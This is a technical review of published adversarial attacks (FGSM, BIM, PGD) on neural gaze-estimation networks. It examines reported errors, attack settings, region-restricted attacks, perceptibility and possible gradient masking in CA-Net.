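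Kurakin and colleagues compared the two methods against a standard image classifier using 50,000 images. A single step halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest bound, ε = 2, but increasing ε had little further effect until about 32. BIM was more effective below ε = 48 and did less visible damage to the images.

The gaze experiments include a near equivalent of FGSM in the runs at ε = 1 with steps of 2 or 4 levels. Because of clipping, both step sizes should produce identical images. Xu and colleagues report identical errors for the two step sizes in all six combinations of network and dataset, which suggests that the code matches the formula. With α = 1, a pixel value whose gradient sign has flipped can return to its original level instead of jumping to the opposite limit, and the attack runs for five iterations instead of four. Full-Face's prediction then ends up 6° closer to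 the target than with the larger steps.

Feng's direct comparison is harder to use. FGSM at ε = 4 raised the error relative to the true gaze direction to 39.7°, while BIM, with the same bound and ten steps of 0.9, reached only 10.8°, barely above the clean error. Yet in the same thesis, Feng reports 73.1° for an attack that is essentially BIM, with ten steps of 0.6 at ε = 5, starting from the original image. The low BIM result seems much more likely to come from a fault in that run than from a real weakness of the method, but Feng does not explain the gap.

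### Pushing the prediction away from the truth

Feng used projected gradient descent (PGD) in the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard. "Projection" means moving to the nearest permitted image, which under an L∞ bound is the same as the clipping in BIM. PGD differs from BIM by starting at a random point within the bound.

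The attack is untargeted, so the minus sign in the update becomes a plus and the loss measures the distance from the true direction $(\theta, \phi)$. The thesis uses the L1 loss, the sum of the absolute errors in pitch and yaw (up to a constant factor, which the sign function ignores):

$$J = |\hat\theta - \theta| + |\hat\phi - \phi| , \qquad \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J = \mathrm{sign}(\hat\theta-\theta)\,\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\hat\theta + \mathrm{sign}(\hat\phi-\phi)\,\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\hat\phi .$$

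The attack pushes the prediction further in the direction of the network's existing error. If the prediction is already a little too high and too far left, the attack moves it further up and left, even if another direction would have allowed a larger error. The L1 loss also gives a degree of yaw the same weight at every pitch, although at a pitch of 45° one degree of yaw turns the gaze by only about 0.7°.

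With the L1 loss, as with the squared error, standard software returns a gradient of zero when the prediction exactly matches the reference direction, so no pixel changes. This hardly matters when the reference is the recorded true direction, because a network is never exactly right, and an error of 0.001° gives the same gradient signs as an error of 10°. But if the attacker has no recorded direction and uses the network's own prediction on the original image as the reference, the loss starts at exactly zero for every image, and the first step changes nothing.

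Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, use a loss of this kind against networks that predict a car's steering angle, rewarding deviation from the network's own output on the clear image. They avoid the problem by training a second network to add fog to the scene, so the foggy image differs from the original from the start.

When the reference is the network's own output, a pixel attack can start from a random perturbation so that the loss has a slope to follow. Suppose the three-pixel network's output of 12° is the reference, and the random start is (101, 120, 79). The yaw at that start is 12.3°, and the attack increases it to 13.6°. If the random start had lowered the yaw, the attack would have reduced it to 10.4°. Both results are 1.6° from the reference, but on a nonlinear network one direction may allow a much larger error than the other. Targeted attacks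 rarely start without a slope, because the target is usually far from the first prediction.

A random start can keep the perturbation from reaching its limit. Feng used ε = 5 and ten steps of 0.6, so each pixel value could move at most 6 levels. That is enough to reach either limit from the original image, but a value that starts 5 levels below the original and needs to end 5 above it gets only to 1 above. If the gradient signs stayed fixed, 40% of the values would fall short and the average value would reach 84% of the bound, so the random start would weaken the attack on a linear network. The measured error was larger with the random start (78.7° against 73.1°). The network's curvature could explain this, but so could ordinary variation, since the thesis reports clean errors between 8.2° and 9.8° for the same baseline and no spread across repeated runs. The ten steps cover the same 6 levels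 whatever ε is, so at large bounds they are small compared with the starting noise, which probably explains why the error falls again there.

An attacker can also run PGD from several random points and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues tried this on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. They used 100,000 starts per image on a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They argue from this that other attacks using only gradients are unlikely to do much better. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes restarts as useful for most attacks, especially against networks trained to resist them. The BIM procedure of Xu and colleagues has a single, fixed start, so where a network seemed to resist, the attack may have got stuck.

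### Making the noise smoother

A sign attack often moves neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, which looks like grain. To reduce it, Xu and colleagues add a penalty to the angular error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{G}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}),\mathbf{t}) + \lambda_{TV}\,TV(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}),$$

$$TV(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{h-1}\sum_{j=1}^{w-1}\left[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right]}{(h-1)(w-1)} .$$

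$TV$ is the total variation, the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels in an image of height $h$ and width $w$. The weight $\lambda_{TV}$ sets how much smoothness counts. On a plain area of skin, randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 4 levels adds 4ε² = 64 to the total variation, while raising every value by 4 adds nothing.

The gradient of the penalty pushes each pixel towards the average of its four neighbours. Since the update uses only the sign of the combined gradient, the larger of the attack and penalty terms sets the direction in which each pixel changes. Pixels that strongly influence the gaze estimate therefore change in the direction that helps the attack, while the others change to smooth the image.

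The penalty applies to the whole altered image, not just the perturbation, so it also rewards blurring the photograph's own detail, such as the edge of the iris. Applying it to $\tilde{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}$ would smooth only the perturbation.

Xu and colleagues report that the noise became smoother as the weight of the smoothness penalty rose, and that the attacked gaze direction changed only slightly. They support this with example images but give no average errors. For their adversarial patch, the average error relative to the target rose from 10° without the penalty to 38° at the highest weight.

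### Several inputs and several outputs

CA-Net outputs a rough gaze direction and a refined one, and the attack adds their angular errors and computes one gradient from the sum. Suppose raising a pixel value by one level moves the rough direction 0.02° closer to the target but the refined direction 0.01° further away. The sum falls by 0.01°, so the attack raises the value, even though an application would use only the refined direction. This compromise may be small because the refined direction builds on the rough one, but an attacker interested only in the refined direction would minimise only its error.

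Xu and colleagues write only that they attack each type of input independently. This could mean that they perturb each input separately and feed all the altered images to the network together, or that they alter one input and leave the others clean. In the second case, the clean inputs would keep the prediction closer to the true gaze direction, and CA-Net would look more robust than it is.

Even in the first case, the altered face and eye images no longer match, although they come from the same photograph. This does not matter to an attacker who can write directly to the network's inputs. An attacker who can alter only the camera frame would have to compute the gradient back through the cropping and scaling, so that each change to an eye pixel in the frame works in both the face input and the eye input.

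### Earlier attacks on regression

Besides the 2018 work of Nguyen and Raff on tables of numbers, at least two groups had attacked regression models before 2021. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, made an untargeted attack on a network that predicts a steering angle $y$ from a road image. They set no fixed bound and instead minimised

$$\|\boldsymbol\delta\|_2 - c\,\big(F(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol\delta)-y\big)^2 ,$$

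where $F$ is the network and the constant $c$ sets how much a larger error is worth compared with a smaller change. The squared error has almost no slope when the prediction is nearly right, so for accurate predictions the first small change costs more than it gains and the attack may never get going. That could explain the very uneven results on 100 test images. The squared error rose 69-fold in the worst case, but by a factor of only 2.4 in the median case and at most 1.4 for a quarter of the images.

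Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, attacked models that estimate drowsiness or reaction time from electrical signals recorded on the scalp. One of their two methods uses the same sign step and clipping as BIM, with the loss

$$\ell = \max\{g(\mathbf{x}) + t - g(\mathbf{x}'),\; 0\},$$

where $g$ is the model and $t$ the smallest increase in the output that counts as success. Once the output has risen by $t$, the loss and its gradient are zero and the attack stops. Nearly 100% of attempts succeeded, while random noise of similar size never did.

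The fixed-step attack also overshot on a small neural network that estimates drowsiness, raising the output by 0.245 on average when the target was 0.2. The second method, a slower search for the smallest sufficient change, raised it by almost exactly 0.2 with about a third of the distortion.

A gaze attack could use the same stopping rule, for example by halting once the prediction is within 5° of the target. This would provide a success rate and the smallest sufficient change for each image, which an average error at a fixed ε cannot provide.

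## How far does the predicted direction move in experiments?

Published attacks on gaze networks report almost only average errors at a fixed bound. Xu and colleagues tested four networks and found that an attacker with the weights could, on average, move the predictions of three of them almost exactly to a chosen direction about 60° away. This took a bound of about 4 grey levels for Full-Face and 64 for Gaze-Net. Predictions from the fourth network, CA-Net, stayed more than 35° from the targets on average, even at the largest bound.

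### Steering the prediction to a target

Xu and colleagues tested each network on people who were not in its training data. For MPIIGaze and MPIIFaceGaze, they trained on 14 of the 15 people and attacked pictures of the remaining one. For RT-GENE, they held out one of the dataset's groups of people.

The researchers attacked every picture once for each of the four targets. They repeated this on each network for all 42 combinations of seven bounds (ε from 1 to 64, doubling each time) and six step sizes (α from 0.125 to 4). Each average for Full-Face covers 12,000 attacks (3,000 pictures times four targets), all on the same person's face.

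These are the mean errors to the target at α = 0.125, the smallest step size, from a starting distance of roughly 60°:

| Network | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Face | 33.8° | 1.3° | 0.9° | 0.6° |
| RT-GENE | 41.7° | 14.6° | 3.5° | 1.3° |
| Gaze-Net | 57.4° | 49.2° | 26.9° | 1.6° |

With a perturbation bound of ε = 1, Gaze-Net's prediction moves about 3°, less than its ordinary error of 4.6°. It moves about 11° at ε = 4 and about 20° at ε = 8. Somewhere between ε = 4 and ε = 8, Gaze-Net becomes less accurate than guessing the same direction every time, which has an error of 13.9° on MPIIGaze. RT-GENE's prediction moves about 18° at ε = 1, well above its ordinary error of 10.2°.

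A second copy of RT-GENE, trained with data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures), did about as badly, with errors of 39.1°, 16.3°, 3.9° and 1.2° at the same four bounds. One sentence in the paper swaps the labels of the two copies, but their errors are so close that the swap makes little difference here.

A poor choice of step size weakens the attack but does not stop it. With α = 4, the average prediction still ends within 9° of the target at ε = 64 for all three networks. Step size matters much more at ε = 4, where Full-Face's prediction ends 19.2° from the target with the largest steps and 1.3° with the smallest.

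Xu and colleagues also attacked every person or group in turn, but only at ε = 64 and α = 0.125. The mean error to the target was 0.60° for Full-Face, 0.64° for Gaze-Net and 1.77° for RT-GENE. Gaze-Net's average error on its single test person had been 1.6°, so that person was harder to attack than most. These results support the claim that the weakness is general, but they come from the setting that allows the largest changes to the image. It is unknown how much people differ at ε = 4, where a small difference in sensitivity would matter more.

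The averages also hide some failures. For RT-GENE the standard deviation is 3.95°, more than twice the mean of 1.77°, so a minority of attacks must end much further from the target than the mean suggests. If every attack either hit the target exactly or stopped at one fixed distance from it, about 17% would stop 10.6° short. The real distribution is surely less simple, but a user of the system would care about that minority. *UniAda* (2026), a paper on attacking networks that steer a car, describes the usual remedy in regression, which is to count an attack as successful when the output changes by more than a preset amount.

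### Low error to the target, high error to the truth

For the same attacks, Xu and colleagues report that Full-Face's predictions at ε = 16 had a mean error of 60.6° relative to the true direction and 0.9° relative to the target. On average, the attacks therefore moved the predictions to within 1° of targets that were about 60° from the true direction.

Gaze-Net shows the movement part of the way through. The direct angle from the true direction to the target can never exceed the sum of the two errors, so that sum reveals whether the prediction took a detour:

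| Gaze-Net | Error to the true direction | Error to the target | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16 | 34.5° | 26.9° | 61.4° |
| ε = 32 | 49.3° | 11.4° | 60.7° |
| ε = 64 | 58.9° | 1.6° | 60.5° |

The prediction's angular errors from the truth and from the target add up to close to 60°, which is roughly the angle between the truth and the target, so the prediction moves almost straight towards the target. This agreement is also a useful check on the measurements, because a mistake in either set of errors would probably have moved the sum away from 60°.

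Full-Face's predictions are already close to the target at ε = 16, so raising ε to 64 barely changes their error relative to the true gaze direction (60.6° to 60.7°). Within each target, this error has a standard deviation of about 8°, although nearly all predictions lie within a degree or two of the target. Most of the spread must therefore come from the true gaze direction, which varied because the person was looking at different points on the screen.

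The errors for the individual targets also fit the geometry. Full-Face's prediction ends about 69° from the true direction for two targets and about 52° for the other two. These are close to the distances to the upper and lower targets, respectively, for someone looking 10° below the lens. However, the paper describes its target coordinates as pitch first and yaw second, which would make the two 69° targets an upper and a lower one on the same side. The paper probably lists yaw first, as on an ordinary graph. The order doesn't affect the averages over all four targets.

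### Pushing the prediction anywhere

In the bachelor thesis *Adversarial Attack and Training on Deep Learning-based Gaze estimation*, Feng attacked a smaller network, aiming to move the prediction away from the truth in any direction. The network follows LeNet, an early design for reading handwritten digits, and has two convolutional layers. Feng trained it for 20 passes on 224 × 224 pixel face pictures of 14 people from MPIIFaceGaze and tested it on the fifteenth person. The mean error was 2.3° on the training pictures and 8.2° on the new person.

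The default attack was PGD with ε = 5 and ten steps of 0.6 levels. It raised the error to the true direction to 78.7°. That exceeds the 60° or so in the targeted experiments because no target limits how far the prediction can go. Here are the main undefended results from the thesis, from several kinds of noise and attack:

| Change to the picture | ε | Steps | Error to the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
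| None | – | – | 8.2° to 9.8° |
| Gaussian noise | 3 | – | 7.0° |
| Uniform noise | 5 | – | 10.4° |
| FFGSM (one step from a random start) | 3 | 1 of 0.9 | 9.8° |
| BIM | 4 | 10 of 0.9 | 10.8° |
| FGSM | 4 | 1 of 4 | 39.7° |
| MI-FGSM (steps with momentum) | 8 | 10 of 0.4 | 58.1° |
| PGD, no random start | 5 | 10 of 0.6 | 73.1° |
| PGD, random start | 5 | 10 of 0.6 | 78.7° |
| EOT-PGD (averaged gradients) | 6 | 10 of 0.6 | 81.3° |

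The table does not reliably show which method is best because the settings differ so much. FFGSM takes a single step of less than one grey level, so it was unlikely to have much effect. MI-FGSM can change a pixel value by at most 4 grey levels, although its bound is 8. Feng names EOT-PGD as the most effective attack, but averaging repeated gradients has no effect unless the network's output varies from run to run. Otherwise, EOT-PGD is ordinary PGD with a slightly larger bound.

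Feng also attacked a deeper network based on AlexNet, which had an error of about 6.8° without an attack. The default attack raised its error to 34.9°, less than half the figure for the LeNet-type network. Full-Face is also based on AlexNet, and Xu and colleagues moved its prediction by nearly 60° at ε = 4. The two results need not conflict, because Full-Face takes images with four times as many pixels and the attack on it ran for more steps. But they suggest that gaze networks based on AlexNet differ in how vulnerable they are.

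Feng reports no attack on the most accurate network in the thesis, a ResNet calibrated on 100 pictures of the test person. Its error was around 2°.

### Does random noise do the same?

Xu and colleagues do not compare their attacks with random noise of the same size, so the errors they report could come mostly from the networks' sensitivity to any change in the image rather than from the use of gradients. The thesis makes this comparison for one small network. Uniform noise of up to 5 levels raised the error from 9.8° to 10.4°, while the attack with the same bound raised it to 78.7°.

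With Gaussian noise, the error was 7.0°, lower than any of the clean errors Feng reports for this network. Noise is unlikely to have made the network more accurate, so the difference probably comes from variation between training runs, which is far too small to explain a rise of 70°.

The 0.7° rise in error under uniform noise is small, but larger than a linear model predicts. If an attack shifted a linear network's prediction by 70° on images of this size, uniform noise with the same bound would shift it by roughly 0.1°, or about 0.5° if only 5% of the pixel values mattered. These shifts would also point in random directions, so they would partly cancel in the average error. The larger rise may occur because noise affects the network in ways that a linear estimate misses, or the two measurements may differ by chance.

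### Results that do not fit

The BIM result does not fit the rest of the table. BIM is PGD without the random start. It gave an error of only 10.8° with ε = 4 and ten steps of 0.9, but PGD without a random start gave 73.1° at ε = 5. Another run of nearly the same attack, which Feng calls PGD2, gave 73.4° at ε = 8.

The different bounds cannot explain the low BIM figure, since a single FGSM step at ε = 4 reached 39.7°. The BIM figure is close to that of FFGSM, which took one step of 0.9 levels, so the BIM run may have stopped after its first step. This result should not count as evidence about BIM as a method.

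The thesis describes PGD2 as PGD without a random start, but its list of settings for PGD2 includes one. This inconsistency makes PGD2 a weak basis for comparison with BIM, although the separate run at ε = 5 leads to the same conclusion.

The thesis also reports that the error peaks at 81.6° when ε is about 31, then falls to around 30° as ε grows further. A well-run attack cannot become weaker as ε grows. Every image allowed at ε = 31 is also allowed at ε = 100, so the worst image within the larger bound produces an error at least as large.

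The fall must come from the search, because at ε = 31 the random start alone moves a pixel value by about 15 levels on average, far more than the ten small steps can correct. At the largest bounds, random noise covers most of the face, and the remaining 30° of error comes more from the damaged image than from the attack. The same check raises no concern about the main experiments of Xu and colleagues, where the error to the target falls with every increase in ε, at every step size, for Full-Face, RT-GENE and Gaze-Net.

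The thesis's main finding holds despite these problems. Several iterative attacks with different settings all pushed the error above 45°, while the error in the noise runs stayed near the clean error. A figure such as 78.7° is best read as "very large" rather than as a precise value.

### Would anyone see the change?

Xu and colleagues write that the altered pictures look similar to the originals. At large bounds, their example pictures do look similar for the smallest steps, but not for steps of 1 or 4 levels. They did not measure the changes to the pictures or ask viewers whether they looked similar.

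Feng tried to determine when the attack becomes visible, using the mean squared error (the average of the squared changes in pixel value). Feng was the only viewer, and saw no trace of the attack below 20 and faint traces on close inspection above 22. Feng therefore took 22 as the limit of human perception, and lists a test with more participants as future work.

Changing every value by 4.7 levels, just under 2% of the scale, gives a mean squared error of 22. Changing 1% of the values by 47 levels and leaving the rest the same gives the same error, but could look like a distinct smudge. The error also does not depend on where the change is, although most people would notice grain on a smooth cheek sooner than in an eyebrow.

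As a rough limit for noise spread evenly over a picture, though, Feng's limit agrees with what Xu and colleagues saw. If the gradient signs flip at random, the typical change of 4 levels at ε = 64 and α = 0.125 gives a mean squared error of 16, which is below the limit. The typical change of 23 levels at α = 4 gives an error of more than 500, far above the limit.

The estimate suits Full-Face best, because that model's prediction reaches the target early and then moves back and forth across it. Gaze-Net's prediction approaches the target for much longer. It is still 11.4° away at ε = 32, and doubling the bound reduces the distance to 1.6°, so many pixel values had probably reached the 32-level limit. Even if only a tenth of them had, the mean squared error would exceed 100.

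Such estimates are unnecessary at a bound of 4, because no picture made under it can have a mean squared error above 16. At that bound, Full-Face's prediction comes within 1.3° of the target, RT-GENE's covers about three quarters of the distance, and Gaze-Net's covers less than a fifth. The claim that an invisible change can redirect the prediction completely therefore has good support for Full-Face and partial support for RT-GENE. For Gaze-Net, nobody has shown that the changes needed for a full 60° turn would go unnoticed.

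Whether people can see the noise may matter less than either study assumes. A gaze tracker processes many frames a second, and people rarely look at the cropped images that go into the network. An attacker who can change those images mainly needs to avoid detection by software, and neither study tests whether software could detect the noise.

### Does the change survive in an image file?

Xu and colleagues do not report rounding their altered pictures to whole grey levels, as an ordinary 8-bit file requires, before measuring the error.

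Rounding can erase a weak attack. Full-Face's predicted direction turns by about 26° at ε = 1, so changing each value by only about 0.4 levels is enough to turn it by 10°. If an attacker takes three steps of 0.125 levels in the same direction, every value is 0.375 levels from the original and the prediction is about 10° off, but saving the picture rounds every value back to the original. The attacker could avoid this by changing roughly 40% of the values by one whole level and leaving the others alone.

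The published results already include attacks that rounding cannot affect. If the original pixel values are whole numbers, steps of 1, 2 or 4 levels keep them whole, and so does clipping to a whole-number bound. The mean errors to the target at α = 1 are:

| Network | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Face | 39.0° | 8.6° | 6.2° | 3.8° |
| RT-GENE | 46.7° | 24.4° | 7.9° | 3.2° |
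| Gaze-Net | 57.5° | 49.7° | 29.0° | 4.0° |

These attacks are less precise than those with the smallest steps, especially on Full-Face and RT-GENE at ε = 4, but changing each value in a file by at most 4 levels can still bring Full-Face's average prediction within 9° of the target. An attacker could probably do better by taking small steps and rounding only at the end, because at bounds of 4 or more the rounding errors should act mostly like weak random noise. Saving the altered pictures and running the network on them again would test this in minutes.

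### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

No published study appears to have repeated these attacks on a gaze network from 2024 to 2026. The thesis comes closest to a replication, but it uses a different network, picture size and attack goal. It does confirm, on the same face dataset, that computed changes of about 5 levels can cause errors of tens of degrees. The figures for Full-Face, RT-GENE and Gaze-Net come from only one paper.

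Two related papers study different attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Classifiers for Eye-based User Modelling* (2020) used FGSM to fool programs that work out what type of document a person is reading from their recorded eye movements. These programs take gaze data as input, so the attack happens after an estimator has turned a picture into a direction. Surdykowski (2025), in *Full Image Backdoor Attacks on Gaze Estimation Networks*, studied networks that someone had tampered with during training.

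*Gaze4HRI* (2026) tested a different kind of robustness in several newer gaze networks by measuring their error when a person's head and eyes point in different directions. The networks had not trained on the people or recordings used in the test. For MCGaze trained on the Gaze360 dataset, each extra degree between head and eyes added 0.99° of error, so glancing 40° to the side without turning the head could add about 40° of error without any attack. Networks trained on a different dataset, ETH-X, were much less affected. They may still be vulnerable to computed perturbations, because a network can handle unusual head positions and still be sensitive to small, coordinated changes in its input pixels.

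## Which parts of the face and which network designs matter most?

An attacker who can change only the eyes, or only the area outside the eyes, nose and mouth, can steer Full-Face's prediction almost exactly to the target. Changing only the nose or only the mouth moves the prediction about halfway there. Among network designs, Xu and colleagues call CA-Net the most robust because its predictions never came close to the targets. However, this looks more like a limit on the directions CA-Net can output than robustness, and changes of just four grey levels make it less accurate than a constant guess.

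### Attacking one region at a time

Xu and colleagues divided the face image into eyes, nose, mouth and everything else. They then repeated the targeted attack on Full-Face with ε = 32 and α = 0.25, changing only the pixels in the chosen regions.

| Regions the attack could change | Mean error to the target | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.28° | 0.37° |
| Nose | 30.3° | 12.5° |
| Mouth | 26.6° | 18.1° |
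| Everything else | 1.05° | 0.65° |
| Nose and mouth | 4.4° | 7.7° |
| Eyes and nose | 0.32° | 0.37° |
| Eyes and mouth | 0.34° | 0.38° |
| Eyes, nose and mouth | 0.41° | 0.42° |
| Whole face | 1.42° | 0.61° |

The prediction starts about 60° from the target. The nose attack moves it about 30° and the mouth attack about 34°. These shifts add up to just enough to cover the distance, and the combined attack ends only 4.4° from the target on average.

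Xu and colleagues conclude that the eyes are the most vulnerable region because attacking them gave the lowest error in the table. This conclusion is hard to accept, because the attack on "everything else" also moved the gaze estimate about 59 of the 60 degrees towards the target. The difference of 0.8° between the two attacks is smaller than Full-Face's ordinary error of 2.5°. A bound of 1 or 2 grey levels might have shown a clearer difference between the regions, since neither attack would be likely to reach the target. The regions also differ in area, and without pixel counts nobody can compare the influence of one eye pixel with that of one cheek pixel.

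### Why did the whole-face attack do worse?

The table lists a worse result for changing the whole face (1.42°) than for changing only the eyes (0.28°), so the whole-face search must have missed the best image. An attacker allowed to change the whole face can still choose to change only the eyes, so the best whole-face image must be at least as good as the best eyes-only image.

Step size probably explains this. With the whole face and ε = 32, the error was 4.92° at a step size of α = 1, 2.57° at 0.5, 1.42° at 0.25 and 0.67° at 0.125. The error roughly halves each time the step size halves, as expected if the prediction keeps jumping back and forth over the target and the best image lands within some fraction of a jump. Each jump is about α times the total sensitivity of the pixels the attack may change, so an attack on fewer pixels makes shorter jumps and can land closer to the target.

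If so, the final errors give some indication of sensitivity, at least for attacks that could have moved the gaze estimate further than they needed to. Sensitivities add up across regions, so these errors should too. Attacking the eyes, nose and mouth together left an error of 0.41°, and attacking the rest of the face left 1.05°. These sum to 1.46°, close to the 1.42° left by attacking the whole face. By this estimate, the eyes account for about a fifth of Full-Face's total sensitivity and the area outside the eyes, nose and mouth for about three quarters, which reverses the published ranking.

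Differences of about a degree in pictures of one person are weak evidence for that conclusion. A direct check would take little computation, since it would only require computing the gradient once for each original picture and summing its absolute values within each region.

High sensitivity outside the eyes would not prove that Full-Face estimates gaze from skin, because altered pixels on the brow or cheek can also change the features that the network computes over the eyes. Its last feature maps form a 13 × 13 grid, and with AlexNet's usual filter sizes, each cell depends on a patch about 195 pixels wide, or 44% of the picture's width.

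Full-Face also computes a weight for each region of the face from the input image. Zhang and colleagues, who designed it, expected the eyes always to contribute and the rest of the face to have subtler effects that depend on head pose and lighting. Because the weights come from the image, an attack can change both a region's features and how much that region counts.

### What the attention maps can and cannot show

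Xu and colleagues made their attention maps with Score-CAM, a method designed for image classifiers. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map from a late layer to the size of the picture and uses it as a mask that hides whatever the map does not mark. It then runs the network on every masked picture. The masks that raise the output most receive the most weight in the final coloured map.

Full-Face's maps centre on the eyes before an attack. After an attack on the nose or mouth, they centre on the attacked region, and after an attack on "everything else" they are more diffuse. Xu and colleagues propose that the more attention remains on the eyes after an attack, the closer the prediction gets to the target. The combined attack on the nose and mouth does not fit this rule well, because it leaves almost no attention on the eyes but still moves the prediction about 56°.

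The maps are much more useful for describing an attack afterwards than for predicting where one will work. If the nose dominates the map of an attacked picture, the altered nose is probably driving the new prediction. But the area outside the eyes, nose and mouth had little weight in the maps before the attack, and changing it was still enough to produce the target prediction. A mask shows or hides a whole region, so it can't imitate the thousands of small, coordinated changes an attack makes.

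Using Score-CAM for regression is also a problem because it favours masks that raise the network's output. That makes sense for a classifier, whose output for "cat" rises with the evidence for a cat, but a larger yaw only means a gaze direction further to one side. Xu and colleagues do not state which output they used in place of a class score.

### How far did CA-Net's prediction move?

With ε = 64 and α = 0.125, CA-Net's predictions ended 36.5° from the targets on MPIIFaceGaze and 37.4° on EYEDIAP, averaged over all test people. For one test person in each dataset, with the same step size, the error to the target changed with the bound as follows:

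| Network and dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-Net, MPIIFaceGaze | 50.1° | 45.2° | 41.5° | 39.4° | 38.2° | 37.6° |
| CA-Net, EYEDIAP | 48.8° | 44.2° | 41.1° | 39.4° | 38.4° | 37.6° |
| Gaze-Net, MPIIGaze | 57.4° | 54.5° | 49.2° | 40.2° | 26.9° | 1.6° |

Up to ε = 8, CA-Net's prediction gets closer to the target than Gaze-Net's does. CA-Net looks more robust only at larger bounds.

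Xu and colleagues give no errors to the true direction for CA-Net, but the triangle inequality provides a minimum:

$$\text{error to the truth} \;\ge\; \text{distance from truth to target} \;-\; \text{error to the target}.$$

For the test person in MPIIFaceGaze, the angle between the true gaze direction and the attack's target direction averages about 60°. At ε = 64, CA-Net's predictions were therefore at least 22° from the true direction on average. Cheng and colleagues report an error of about 4° for CA-Net on unaltered images, so the attack must have moved the prediction by roughly 20°.

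CA-Net is more fragile than Gaze-Net, judged by the ε at which error exceeds the 13.9° from always guessing the average direction. CA-Net's minimum error is already about 18° at ε = 4, while Gaze-Net's error passes 13.9° only between ε = 4 and ε = 8.

### Why did it stop?

CA-Net's prediction moves about 10° at the first grey level but less than 1° between ε = 16 and ε = 64. Real robustness is a poor explanation for this plateau, because if CA-Net were insensitive to small changes, its prediction should move slowly and keep moving as the bound grows, as Gaze-Net's does.

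A limited output range fits the results better. In the laptop data, the corners of the range of true gaze directions are 49.6° from the upper targets and 33.5° from the lower ones. CA-Net's predictions ended about 46° and 27° from those targets, only a few degrees beyond the corners.

The attacked predictions also ended in nearly the same place whichever way the person had been looking. For each MPIIFaceGaze target, CA-Net's final error has a standard deviation of only 1.3° to 3.9°. The starting distances have a spread of 8°, and the final spread should have stayed near that if the attack had turned every prediction by a similar amount. Xu and colleagues take this clustering as clear evidence of robustness, but a network that cannot output directions much beyond its training range would produce it too.

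The data alone cannot impose such a limit, because Full-Face and Gaze-Net learned from the same 15 people and still reached the targets. Nor does CA-Net's published design contain an obvious one. It passes information from the face to the eyes through gates, using the update

$$\mathbf{h}_{i+1} = (1-\mathbf{z}_i)\,\mathbf{h}_i + \mathbf{z}_i\,\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_{i+1},$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the internal signal, $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ a proposed new signal and $\mathbf{z}$ a set of gate values between 0 and 1. Gates of this type usually keep the new signal between −1 and 1. Cheng and colleagues used rectified linear units for it, which have no upper limit.

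The training settings are more suspicious. Xu and colleagues trained CA-Net with a weight decay of 0.1, against 0.0001 for Full-Face. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each update. At the reported learning rate and batch size, weight decay alone would shrink a CA-Net weight by about 12% in each of the 100 passes through the data, and a Full-Face weight by about 1% in each of 15 passes. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, offsets much of this in the convolutional layers but probably not in the final layers that produce the gaze direction. Small weights in those final layers would pull extreme predictions towards the middle. Xu and colleagues do not report the error of their copy of CA-Net on unaltered images, which might have revealed such a problem.

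The attack may also have been limited if it altered only one type of input at a time. In the original paper, CA-Net's rough direction, which depends only on the face image, has a mean error of 4.65° and the refined direction 4.14°, so the two are at most 8.8° apart on average. If an attack changed only the eye images, the rough direction would not change, and a correction that is normally a few degrees would have to cover 60°. An attack on the face image could change the output more, because the face image affects both the rough direction and the correction.

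### Could the gradients have misled the attack?

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are of little use for finding adversarial perturbations, even though such perturbations exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on this effect. With attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six completely and the seventh partially.

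CA-Net can mask gradients by accident, although it is not a defence. Its gates use a sigmoid function, whose slope is $z(1-z)$, where $z$ is the gate's value. The slope is 0.25 for a half-open gate and about 0.01 for one at 0.99. A small slope does not by itself stop a sign attack, which uses only the gradient's sign. But if some gates close and some rectified linear units switch off, the remaining gradient may lead the attack to a point where no small step improves the result.

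Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- single-step attacks beat iterative ones;
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones;
- attacks with no bound still fail;
- random sampling finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger bound does not bring more success.

CA-Net comes close to showing the last of the five signs of gradient masking. It looks normal on the first, since at ε = 1 many small steps ended nearer the target than a few large ones (50.1° against 53.8° on MPIIFaceGaze). Nobody has published results for the other three. Even passing all five checks would not rule out masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that the signs do not cover every case.

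The third check also needs a change before it suits regression. If the perturbation has no bound, an attacker can turn any picture into any other, so some image will always make a classifier output the wrong class. But a gaze network may not output a 45° yaw for any image, so an attack with that target could fail even if nothing is wrong with the gradients.

A better test would take two photographs, A and B, and use CA-Net's own prediction for B as the target when attacking A. With ε = 255, photograph B is a solution, so if the search fails, the cause is misleading gradients or too few steps. If the attack succeeds, the experimenter can lower ε to 4 and see how easily the attack steers CA-Net within its normal output range. The attack should start from many random points, change all three images together and minimise only the refined error.

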